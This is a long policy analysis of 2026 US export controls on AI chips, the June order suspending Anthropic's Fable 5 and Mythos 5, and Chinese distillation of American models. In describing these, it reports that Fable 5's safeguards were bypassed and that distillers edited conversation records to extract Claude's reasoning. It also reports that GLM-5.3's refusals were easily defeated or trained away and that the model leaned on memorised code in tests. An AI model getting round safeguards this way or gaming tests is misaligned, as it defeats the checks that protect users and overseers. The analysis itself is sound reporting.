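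*Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Bloomberg separately traced a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips in a Chinese data centre to Gigabyte. Super Micro says it does no business with the companies in the Times's report, and Gigabyte is looking into the records. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports that Chinese universities on American blacklists also bought Nvidia chips.

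Court cases also give a partial view of the smuggling. The Justice Department says it has charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. In March prosecutors charged three men tied to Super Micro with scheming to divert servers to China. In an earlier case, the Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty over the export or attempted export of at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. According to prosecutors, workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. That fits SemiAnalysis's suspicion about re-exports from the United States.

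The Justice Department also reports an eighteen-fold rise in export penalties over the Biden administration. That figure covers all export cases, and a few very large fines could account for most of it. The share of smuggled chips that investigators catch would be a more useful measure, but nobody knows what it is.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS announced a new rule in the week of Trump's visit to China, and it took effect on November 19. It is an interim final rule, so the public can comment only afterwards, until January 19, 2027. Unusually, BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) mentions divisions within the administration over chip sales abroad, and the announcement suggests that the Commerce Department lost at least part of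 that argument.

The rule attaches its limit on renting to the chips. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know that it will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of speed on which the chip limits rest. An H100 scores 15,824, so

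12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.

A data centre can therefore provide Chinese companies with up to 758 H100s without a licence, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

Suppose an operator in Johor owns 5,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to Alibaba, which keeps it below the threshold. If it rents another 100 to ByteDance, it needs a licence, because its Chinese customers are counted together and now have 800. The operator has moved no chips, but export law also covers a change in what a chip is used for inside a foreign country. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original export.

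The rule adds together "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data so that they function as a whole. The operator therefore cannot avoid the limit simply by dividing the chips between two buildings. Foreign products with only a small share of American content are usually exempt from the export rules, but this control covers chips built into a foreign server however small that share is.

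Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that select which videos or products to show a user, if the operator meets conditions on reporting and on checking its customers. That could help a company such as ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendations.

To hinder smuggling, the rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, whoever the customer is. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction, but they still need a licence to rent out more than the threshold to Chinese customers. An American cloud company in Malaysia will therefore find it easier to get chips than a local one.

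Chip factories such as TSMC must already presume that certain advanced processors are restricted data-centre chips. The rule also leaves them fewer ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or its parent company has its headquarters. This could make it harder for a company like Huawei to obtain processors from TSMC through an intermediary.

### What the rule leaves open

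A Chinese company can still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, because the chips never leave the country and so are not exported. Nanos and colleagues give this as an example of a gap that only the government can close, and on November 12 a group of senators asked the Commerce Department to deal with American subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It is an odd gap to leave, though the US government could inspect or shut down a data centre in Texas more easily than one in Johor.

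Small-scale renting also remains legal. With 758 H100s, DeepSeek could have repeated the main training run for its V3 model in just under five months, compared with about eight weeks on the 2,048 chips it used. The hypothetical frontier run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would take more than 12 years on those 758 chips. The threshold rules out frontier training at a single site but not the training of smaller models. It restricts running models less, because a company can spread that work across many unconnected data centres and stay below the limit in each.

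The rule is less effective against chips already in place. An operator that ignores the 90-day deadline will "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat only to a company that plans to buy more chips. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable". BIS had advised for years that renting out computing power was not an export, so an operator that relied on this advice would have a good argument in court.

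Enforcement also depends on what the seller knows. A Chinese developer could rent through a start-up in Singapore that hides its ownership. The rule expects data centres and exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership, but American officials did not inspect Megaspeed until June 2025, even though it was a large and well-known customer. The new licences should make diversion riskier, because a buyer in Malaysia will have to tell BIS where the chips are going before they leave. They will also give BIS many more applications to read and sites to check.

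For now, companies are being more cautious than the rule requires. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order. Some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have suspended loans for related projects.

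Trump added to the uncertainty on November 20. He said the United States was not allowing data centres to go to other countries and threatened "tremendous penalties", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The rule does allow such data centres, with a licence where required. Trump gave no details and said he had not yet told his officials.

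### Malaysia and Beijing respond

Malaysia has the most to lose among the host countries. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, warns that projects relying on demand from Chinese companies may now be at risk. Shares in the Malaysian company MN Holdings fell as much as 19% on November 17, EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reports.

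The Malaysian government has mostly cooperated. Its trade minister told operators to comply, asked Washington to clarify the rule and began investigating alleged re-exports, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). After the Entity List additions, the government said it would advise every data centre in the country not to host the seven listed companies.

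The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, set a limit to this cooperation on December 1. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he would accept an American requirement that US companies send the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. But he would not let Washington stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. His position does little to help a Chinese company that wants to rent Nvidia chips in Johor, because Washington can withhold the chips.

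Beijing called the new controls "economic coercion", according to the Associated Press. But the Chinese government has also kept many licensed H200s out of the mainland to protect domestic chipmakers. Chinese developers short of compute now face Beijing's limits on importing American chips as well as Washington's limits on renting them.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's most advanced chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That is true of Blackwell chips, but the H200 has been for sale to approved Chinese customers since January.

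### Four chip bills in Congress

Congress could give the November rule a firmer legal basis. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the 2018 export control law to remote access, so that BIS could regulate chip rentals directly. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking machines, would give allied countries a deadline to adopt American restrictions and would extend American controls over their companies' machines if they did not. On December 4 Nanos and colleagues still described both bills as on the way. Either bill will lapse if it has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

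The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips such as the H200 to China, much as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to two in January, a week after the administration relaxed its policy on H200s.

The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method is to time a chip's replies to a trusted server. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot shorten the signal's minimum travel time. The smuggler can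 also disconnect the chip, in which case the seller learns that something may be wrong but not where the chip has gone.

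## An export control on a model, the June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreigners use two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even though the models stayed on their servers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order went further than the November 2026 rule on rented computing power, which applies to exported chips.

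### Eighteen days in June

On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to show the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement. Trump had dropped a plan for a 90-day review after companies argued that it would slow them down relative to China, according to R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*.

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to block dangerous requests, especially about cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

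At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to have a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The term "foreign person" includes organisations as well as people, so the order covered a bank in Paris, an Indian engineer on a work visa in Seattle and many of Anthropic's own staff. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

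On June 26 a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, as Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Commerce lifted the whole order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### The reasons and the settlement

Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, who had recently left the White House, defended the order by arguing that Fable was Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails failed, the public would have Mythos (mjtsai, 2026, *Export Control for Fable and Mythos*). He also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model,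 and that the order was a last resort.

Anthropic considered the finding minor. It ran its own tests, in whose result it had an obvious interest, and several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software weaknesses that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. Anthropic also says that CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, has examined both the old and the new safeguards and agrees that they are extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's experts rated the original safeguards more highly than the order implies.

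In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, according to S&P Global (2026).

To settle the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. The filter also stops harmless programming requests more often, and these then go to an older model. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, staff to help test them, and a share of its computing power for government research. It would also report serious failures of its safeguards quickly and work towards a voluntary industry standard. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting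 a scale for rating the severity of such failures.

HSF Kramer also noticed that Anthropic's privacy policy now says the company may collect users' citizenship and nationality. With that information, Anthropic might be able to cut off only foreign nationals if a similar order came.

### Whether an answer is an export

Suppose a programmer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, and a server in Oregon computes the answer. The server sends back the answer, but the model's weights stay in Oregon. If the model had a trillion weights stored at 16 bits each, they would fill 2 terabytes. An answer of 1,000 tokens fills about 4 kilobytes, one 500-millionth as much.

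Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions that Lutnick's letter relied on. One provision, in the 2018 export control act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce still had to show that using a model over a network counts as exporting it.

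Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the government had at least a plausible case. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he separates three things the government might claim to control. The first is the model's weights, which fit export law best because they are the technology itself, but a control on them would affect only the foreign employees who handle them. The second is the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use certain items, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. The third is all access to the model, including requests for something as harmless as a cake recipe. The letter's broad wording suggests this last claim, which is the hardest to defend.

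According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, letting a foreigner in the United States use a model is a deemed export only if it releases technology or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and Fable users see the model's answers but not its weights, code or design. The essay also questions whether the government could base its case on the answers instead, because the letter lists the models as the controlled items and doesn't specify which weapons or other controlled goods their answers might help build.

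The BIS opinions that rented computing power falls outside the export rules also weaken the government's case. Mayer Brown found them still on the bureau's website in June. The House's January vote for the Remote Access Security Act suggests that most members also thought the bureau lacked power over remote access. The vote is not conclusive, because legislatures sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

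The government could reply that access gives away part of the technology because it makes distillation possible. Anthropic would find this awkward to dispute after its own complaints about Chinese companies. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to the source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is good, but the rules explicitly exempt object code and have no such exemption for AI models. Distillation also takes a huge number of questions, so it might justify limits on heavy automated use, but it is a poor reason to bar a Canadian from using the model at all.

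Even if access counts as an export, the order was far broader than the danger its legal basis describes. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for a restriction this broad.

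### Classification 4E091

The Biden administration had taken a narrower approach. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added an entry to the Commerce Control List, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. The imagined training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would therefore have produced a controlled model. A developer would generally have needed a licence to copy the weights to a server abroad, with exceptions for close allies, but could have let foreigners use the model on a server in the United States without one. The entry exempted published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, likens this to guarding a factory while its blueprints are online.

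During the June dispute, 4E091 was still in the regulations but dormant, like the rest of the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS removed it in November 2026. The control list now has no entry written for model weights. Washington has given up the kind of control best suited to export law, but it still claims control over access, for which that law is poorly suited.

### A private letter and the ways to challenge it

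Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which Commerce privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something. The requirement takes effect at once. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking machines to particular Chinese customers, and often follows them with a public rule. In April 2025, Commerce used one to restrict exports of Nvidia's H20 chip.

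BIS can also issue a published rule quickly, because it doesn't have to consult the public first. Unlike a letter, a published rule can be read by everyone and applies to every company whose product meets its terms. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could have used an existing holding category, 0Y521, to control AI models above stated technical limits. OpenAI and Google would then have known whether their own models were covered. A letter also avoids some checks within the government. Kessler told the House committee that the June letter did not go through, or need, the interagency review that licence applications get.

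Anthropic chose to negotiate. It could have applied for licences and appealed against a refusal, but only within the department whose head had signed the letter. A court case would also have been difficult, because the 2018 act exempts most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A plaintiff therefore has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) points out that judges also tend to defer to the government on national security.

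One of its customers did sue after its programmers in Canada lost access to Fable 5. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, went to federal court in Washington on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. Its complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no court decided whether using a hosted model is an export.

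### Weights as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution might limit such controls even if the 2018 act allows them. The argument goes back to the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program that required an export licence. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled in his favour, finding that source code could be protected speech and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion. The ruling is well known, but it is a weaker precedent because the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never issued another.

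If code is speech, model weights may be too, and requiring a licence to publish them may be censorship. An essay in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that language models have a clear claim to be speech in their own right. The government would then need a compelling reason to restrict them and would have to draft the restriction narrowly. Another Lawfare essay replies that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, while weights only instruct a machine. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also in Lawfare, finds the speech argument weak too, though its writers disagree about whether the safety bill they discuss was a good idea.

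The sceptics have the better case on weights, because nobody can learn what an author thinks by reading a trillion numbers, even though researchers do study them. The argument would also have done little for Anthropic in June, because it was not trying to publish weights. Its American customers might have had a stronger claim, since the shutdown deprived them of answers in ordinary language, and the First Amendment protects receiving information as well as giving it. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes a comment by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who wants lawyers to look for cases that could establish the *use* of frontier AI as protected expression.

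Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system for them. In free speech cases, courts have usually required clear standards, short deadlines and prompt review by a judge. A licensing system with those features would be better even if weights turned out not to be speech.

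### What the order did for security

The best argument for the order is that Commerce had to act before it knew how bad the problem was. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software weaknesses better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If the safeguards on the public version had really failed, Chinese intelligence would have needed only an account to use those abilities. Going without a chatbot for eighteen days is worth it to avoid a serious attack on a power grid.

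But this is an argument for withdrawing the model from everyone until Anthropic had fixed it, which happened only because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans. Lutnick's letter singled out foreigners because export law is about foreigners. The order would therefore have let an American criminal keep using the model, although a cyberattack can come from anyone. R Street points out that Americans could also have forwarded answers to foreigners, and that users can easily disguise their location.

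The order achieved little against China in particular. Anthropic already barred customers in China, so any who used its models were hiding their location, and a licence requirement does not make that harder. If Anthropic's tests are right, Chinese hackers could also have found the weaknesses described in Amazon's report with Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. But the tests do not rule out that the same method might have unlocked something worse, which the government may have feared.

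The order hindered people who were working on the problem. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was testing them, as did the organisations that were using Mythos 5 to repair software. Rozenshtein warned that the restriction might keep Anthropic's foreign researchers from working on the fault that the government wanted fixed. Those researchers had to wait until June 26 for an exemption.

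There is little reporting on how allied governments reacted. Tech Jack Solutions, a small technology site, wrote that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had reportedly raised concerns about the concentration of AI in few hands, and that the European Union had made no formal response. Commentators expected the larger effect to come later. R Street called the order an advertisement for other countries to build their own AI or find other suppliers. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from DeepLearning.AI, an education company whose founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board, makes the same prediction. If they are right, the order damaged Washington's other aim, to have the world run on American technology. A business in Toronto now has a reason to keep an open Chinese model in reserve, because it can store the weights on its own computers, where the Commerce Department cannot switch the model off.

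### Whether the order met ordinary standards of legality

A developer reading the published rules on June 11 would have had no warning of the order. BIS had written in its opinions that remote access fell outside the rules, and the president had disclaimed mandatory licensing nine days earlier. An emergency can excuse short notice, but it does not explain why the letter gave no specific reasons, or why Kessler could offer only general ones five weeks later.

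The order also applied to only one company. The Cato Institute argues that if the administration thinks such restrictions are lawful and necessary, it ought to limit many more models. The government reportedly had no plans to do so, although Anthropic said GPT-5.5 could find the same weaknesses. The government was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's limits on military use, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly welcomed the order. This does not prove that Lutnick meant to punish Anthropic, but a general rule would have made that suspicion much easier to dismiss.

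The press and Congress were more effective checks. Bloomberg published the letter four days after Lutnick sent it. In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for his evidence and the criteria for lifting the order. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies. Kessler later had to answer lawmakers' questions in public. He admitted that there had been no interagency review, which makes it doubtful that Commerce had followed that process.

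Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a process set by statute, with clear rules and a technical basis. Such a law would serve Anthropic's interest by binding its competitors too, but it would also fix most of what was wrong with the June order. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) argues that the government should also have milder measures.

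Congress has not passed such a law, and the threat of another letter already affects other companies. In late June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process. In October the Pentagon official Emil Michael said that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). A company that doubted the government's legal theory would have to withdraw its best model or risk prosecution while it waited for a court to decide.

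## Distillation and Chinese open-weight models

Anthropic bars Chinese companies from using Claude, but a Chinese company can still query it through someone else's account and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. It can then publish that model's weights for anyone to download. American export law is poorly suited to either step because it deals with goods and secrets leaving the country. Distillation takes only text that any customer could buy, and an open-weight model from Beijing is a foreign product entering the country.

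### What one model can learn from another

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it a large number of questions and saves the replies. The developer then trains its own model, the student, to predict those replies one token at a time. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

*L* = −Σ ln *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁),

where *x* is the question, *yₜ* is the token at position *t* in the stronger model's reply, and *p* is the probability the student gives to that token. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11. The sum falls as the student gets better at predicting what the stronger model would write. If the questions are varied enough, the improvement carries over to new ones.

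A model's replies are most useful for distillation when they include the reasoning that led to the answer. Anthropic trained one model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of that reasoning. The first solved 80.4% of the problems in a standard programming test and the second solved 71.8%, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026).

A stronger model can also grade the student model's work. In reinforcement learning, the student tries many problems, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earn high grades more likely. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek used Claude this way. A student trained this way can in principle become better than its grader, which is harder for one that only imitates.

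Distillation cannot replace the student model's general training. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges. If we guess that each contained 2,000 tokens of reply, they would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 460 times as many. Distillation also doesn't provide the chips needed to serve customers, and it tends to leave out the stronger model's safeguards because a developer has no reason to collect refusals.

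### Sixteen million exchanges

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic said three Chinese companies had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and answers to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, control of a computer, vision |
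| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

The companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It says it detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way, and that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic published neither the underlying records nor any reply from the companies, so outsiders cannot check who was behind the accounts.

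Fortune (2026) asked where "industry standard practice begins". Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and the method is legal in itself. Using false accounts breaks Anthropic's terms of service, but a contract is hard to enforce against a company in Beijing, and American copyright law generally does not protect text that a machine wrote by itself. This helps explain why Anthropic wants Congress to make such campaigns illegal.

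In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) also accused Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu of distillation. Their joint advisory calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategy and says the Chinese government probably knew about it.

The advisory lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before at least eight of the 12 existed. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, after the period the advisory describes. DeepSeek could have used the newer models for later versions of V3 and R1, but not for the originals that alarmed investors.

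### How much of China's progress it explains

Anthropic's head of national security policy thinks distillation has cut the American lead roughly in half. We would expect a steady lag if Chinese companies learn from each American model soon after its release, but also if Chinese and American companies read the same research, hire from the same universities and buy similar data. The November House report cites a Forbes estimate that American firms sell Chinese developers about $500 million of training data a year.

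Anthropic's own figures give sceptics some support, because the amount a company copies from Claude does not seem to predict how good its models are. MiniMax held about 87 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek did. Yet when Britain's AI Security Institute tested leading open-weight models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it reported on DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2. DeepSeek may, however, have taken more from other American companies or had more accounts that Anthropic missed.

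The three agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out distilled data. Adding the purchase price of that data would hardly change the figure. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's list price of $15 per million output tokens, and assuming 2,000 tokens per reply, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have cost about $4,500 and all 16 million exchanges $480,000. The larger omission is the money American companies spent developing the models that produced the data.

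Anthropic also argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because extraction on this scale requires advanced chips. That is true of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at each problem, but much less true of imitation, in which a model trains on Claude's replies. Anthropic's chips produce those replies, and training DeepSeek's V3 on 32 billion tokens would take about 0.2% of the compute used for its general training. If imitation is the main problem, better account checks would do more than another limit on chips.

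Anthropic announced such defences in October. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that they cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. The company applies that estimate to "reasoning tokens", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). For its newest models, recently created developer accounts can no longer edit the record of a conversation, which distillers did to make Claude reveal its reasoning. A filter blocks other attempts, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, and Anthropic charges for the blocked requests. It says the filter wrongly stops fewer than one harmless request in 1,000.

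Cutting harvested reasoning by 99% need not reduce distillers' gains by as much. In Anthropic's own test, the student model that saw only summaries lost less than nine percentage points. Distillers can also turn to American companies with weaker defences, as Anthropic warns. But if distillation matters as much as Anthropic believes, and OpenAI and Google adopt similar measures, Chinese models should fall noticeably further behind during 2027. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' requests, which amounted to trillions of tokens.

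### The House report of November 2026

On November 20 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP, both Republicans, published a report on a seven-month investigation. Their staff obtained documents and briefings from the American companies Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They also held closed meetings with agencies, companies and academics, and received classified briefings. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) sets out much of the evidence for the report's five findings.

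| Finding | Main evidence | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| American companies use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of the use is hard to track | The three companies' answers; Chinese models' 41% share of downloads from the leading repository | The downloads, yes |
| Low cost, easy customisation and good performance drive adoption, and the US lacks a competitive alternative | A ranking with the best American open-weight model tenth, behind six Chinese ones | Yes |
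| Much Chinese progress rests on abilities extracted from American models | The September advisory | Only that the agencies assert it |
| China releases open weights deliberately to make others dependent | State policy documents, subsidies, new licence terms | Largely |
| The risks are growing | Tests of the models, military procurement records, a classified annex | Partly |

The case studies make the first two findings convincing. Airbnb's assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen, handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere built Cursor's flagship model on a Moonshot model, but the public learned this only after an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model.

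The chairmen compare this with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. They argue that an AI model is worse, because companies can adapt and rename it until nobody knows where it came from. DoorDash, which had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models, gave more mixed evidence. It told the committees that replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. Huawei also sold its equipment and maintained it for years, whereas Airbnb and DoorDash paid no Chinese developer, and Airbnb runs its models on US servers.

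A Chinese model can still behave badly when it runs on an American server. The report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. Customers therefore have reason to test any model's code before using it, though few would think to include those topics in their test requests.

The military evidence is harder to interpret. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that the Chinese armed forces use DeepSeek and Qwen in cyber training, and that procurement records show them seeking servers that can run these models for a command system. But any army can download those models, so their use is weak evidence of ties between the developers and the Chinese military. The report also describes several visits to Zhipu's headquarters by people linked to a military cyber intelligence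 unit, most recently in August. Those visits suggest a closer relationship, but nobody has disclosed what the visitors discussed.

### Zhipu's GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It gave selected security partners about two weeks to evaluate the model before publishing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model's 320 billion weights fill 320 gigabytes at eight bits each, which is half the memory of a server with eight H100s.

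The House report says that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview, and that the US government considers it the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations. The comparison with Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that the government's own evaluation, which CAISI published on September 17, supports the second claim. But a model can rank first among open-weight models without matching Mythos Preview.

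Independent testing gives reason for caution about the comparison. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks with many dependent steps. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released about eight months before Zhipu announced GLM-5.3. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find faults planted in public software, and it drew on memorised code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models do this too, so such tests can overstate how well any model would find unknown faults.

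The chairmen conclude that nobody can assume Chinese models are still six months behind in cybersecurity. Other evidence mostly supports this, though the gap began to narrow before GLM-5.3. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had similar cyber abilities to a four-month-old Anthropic model. Britain's institute estimated that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

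There is stronger evidence that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak. Fasano and colleagues write that in Anthropic's tests, simple tricks got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same tricks failed against Claude. According to the House report, further training costing an estimated $4,400 cut the model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Even without such training, the model refused none of Irregular's tasks.

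Attackers do not need the newest model. The House report cites public accounts of an attacker who used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October.

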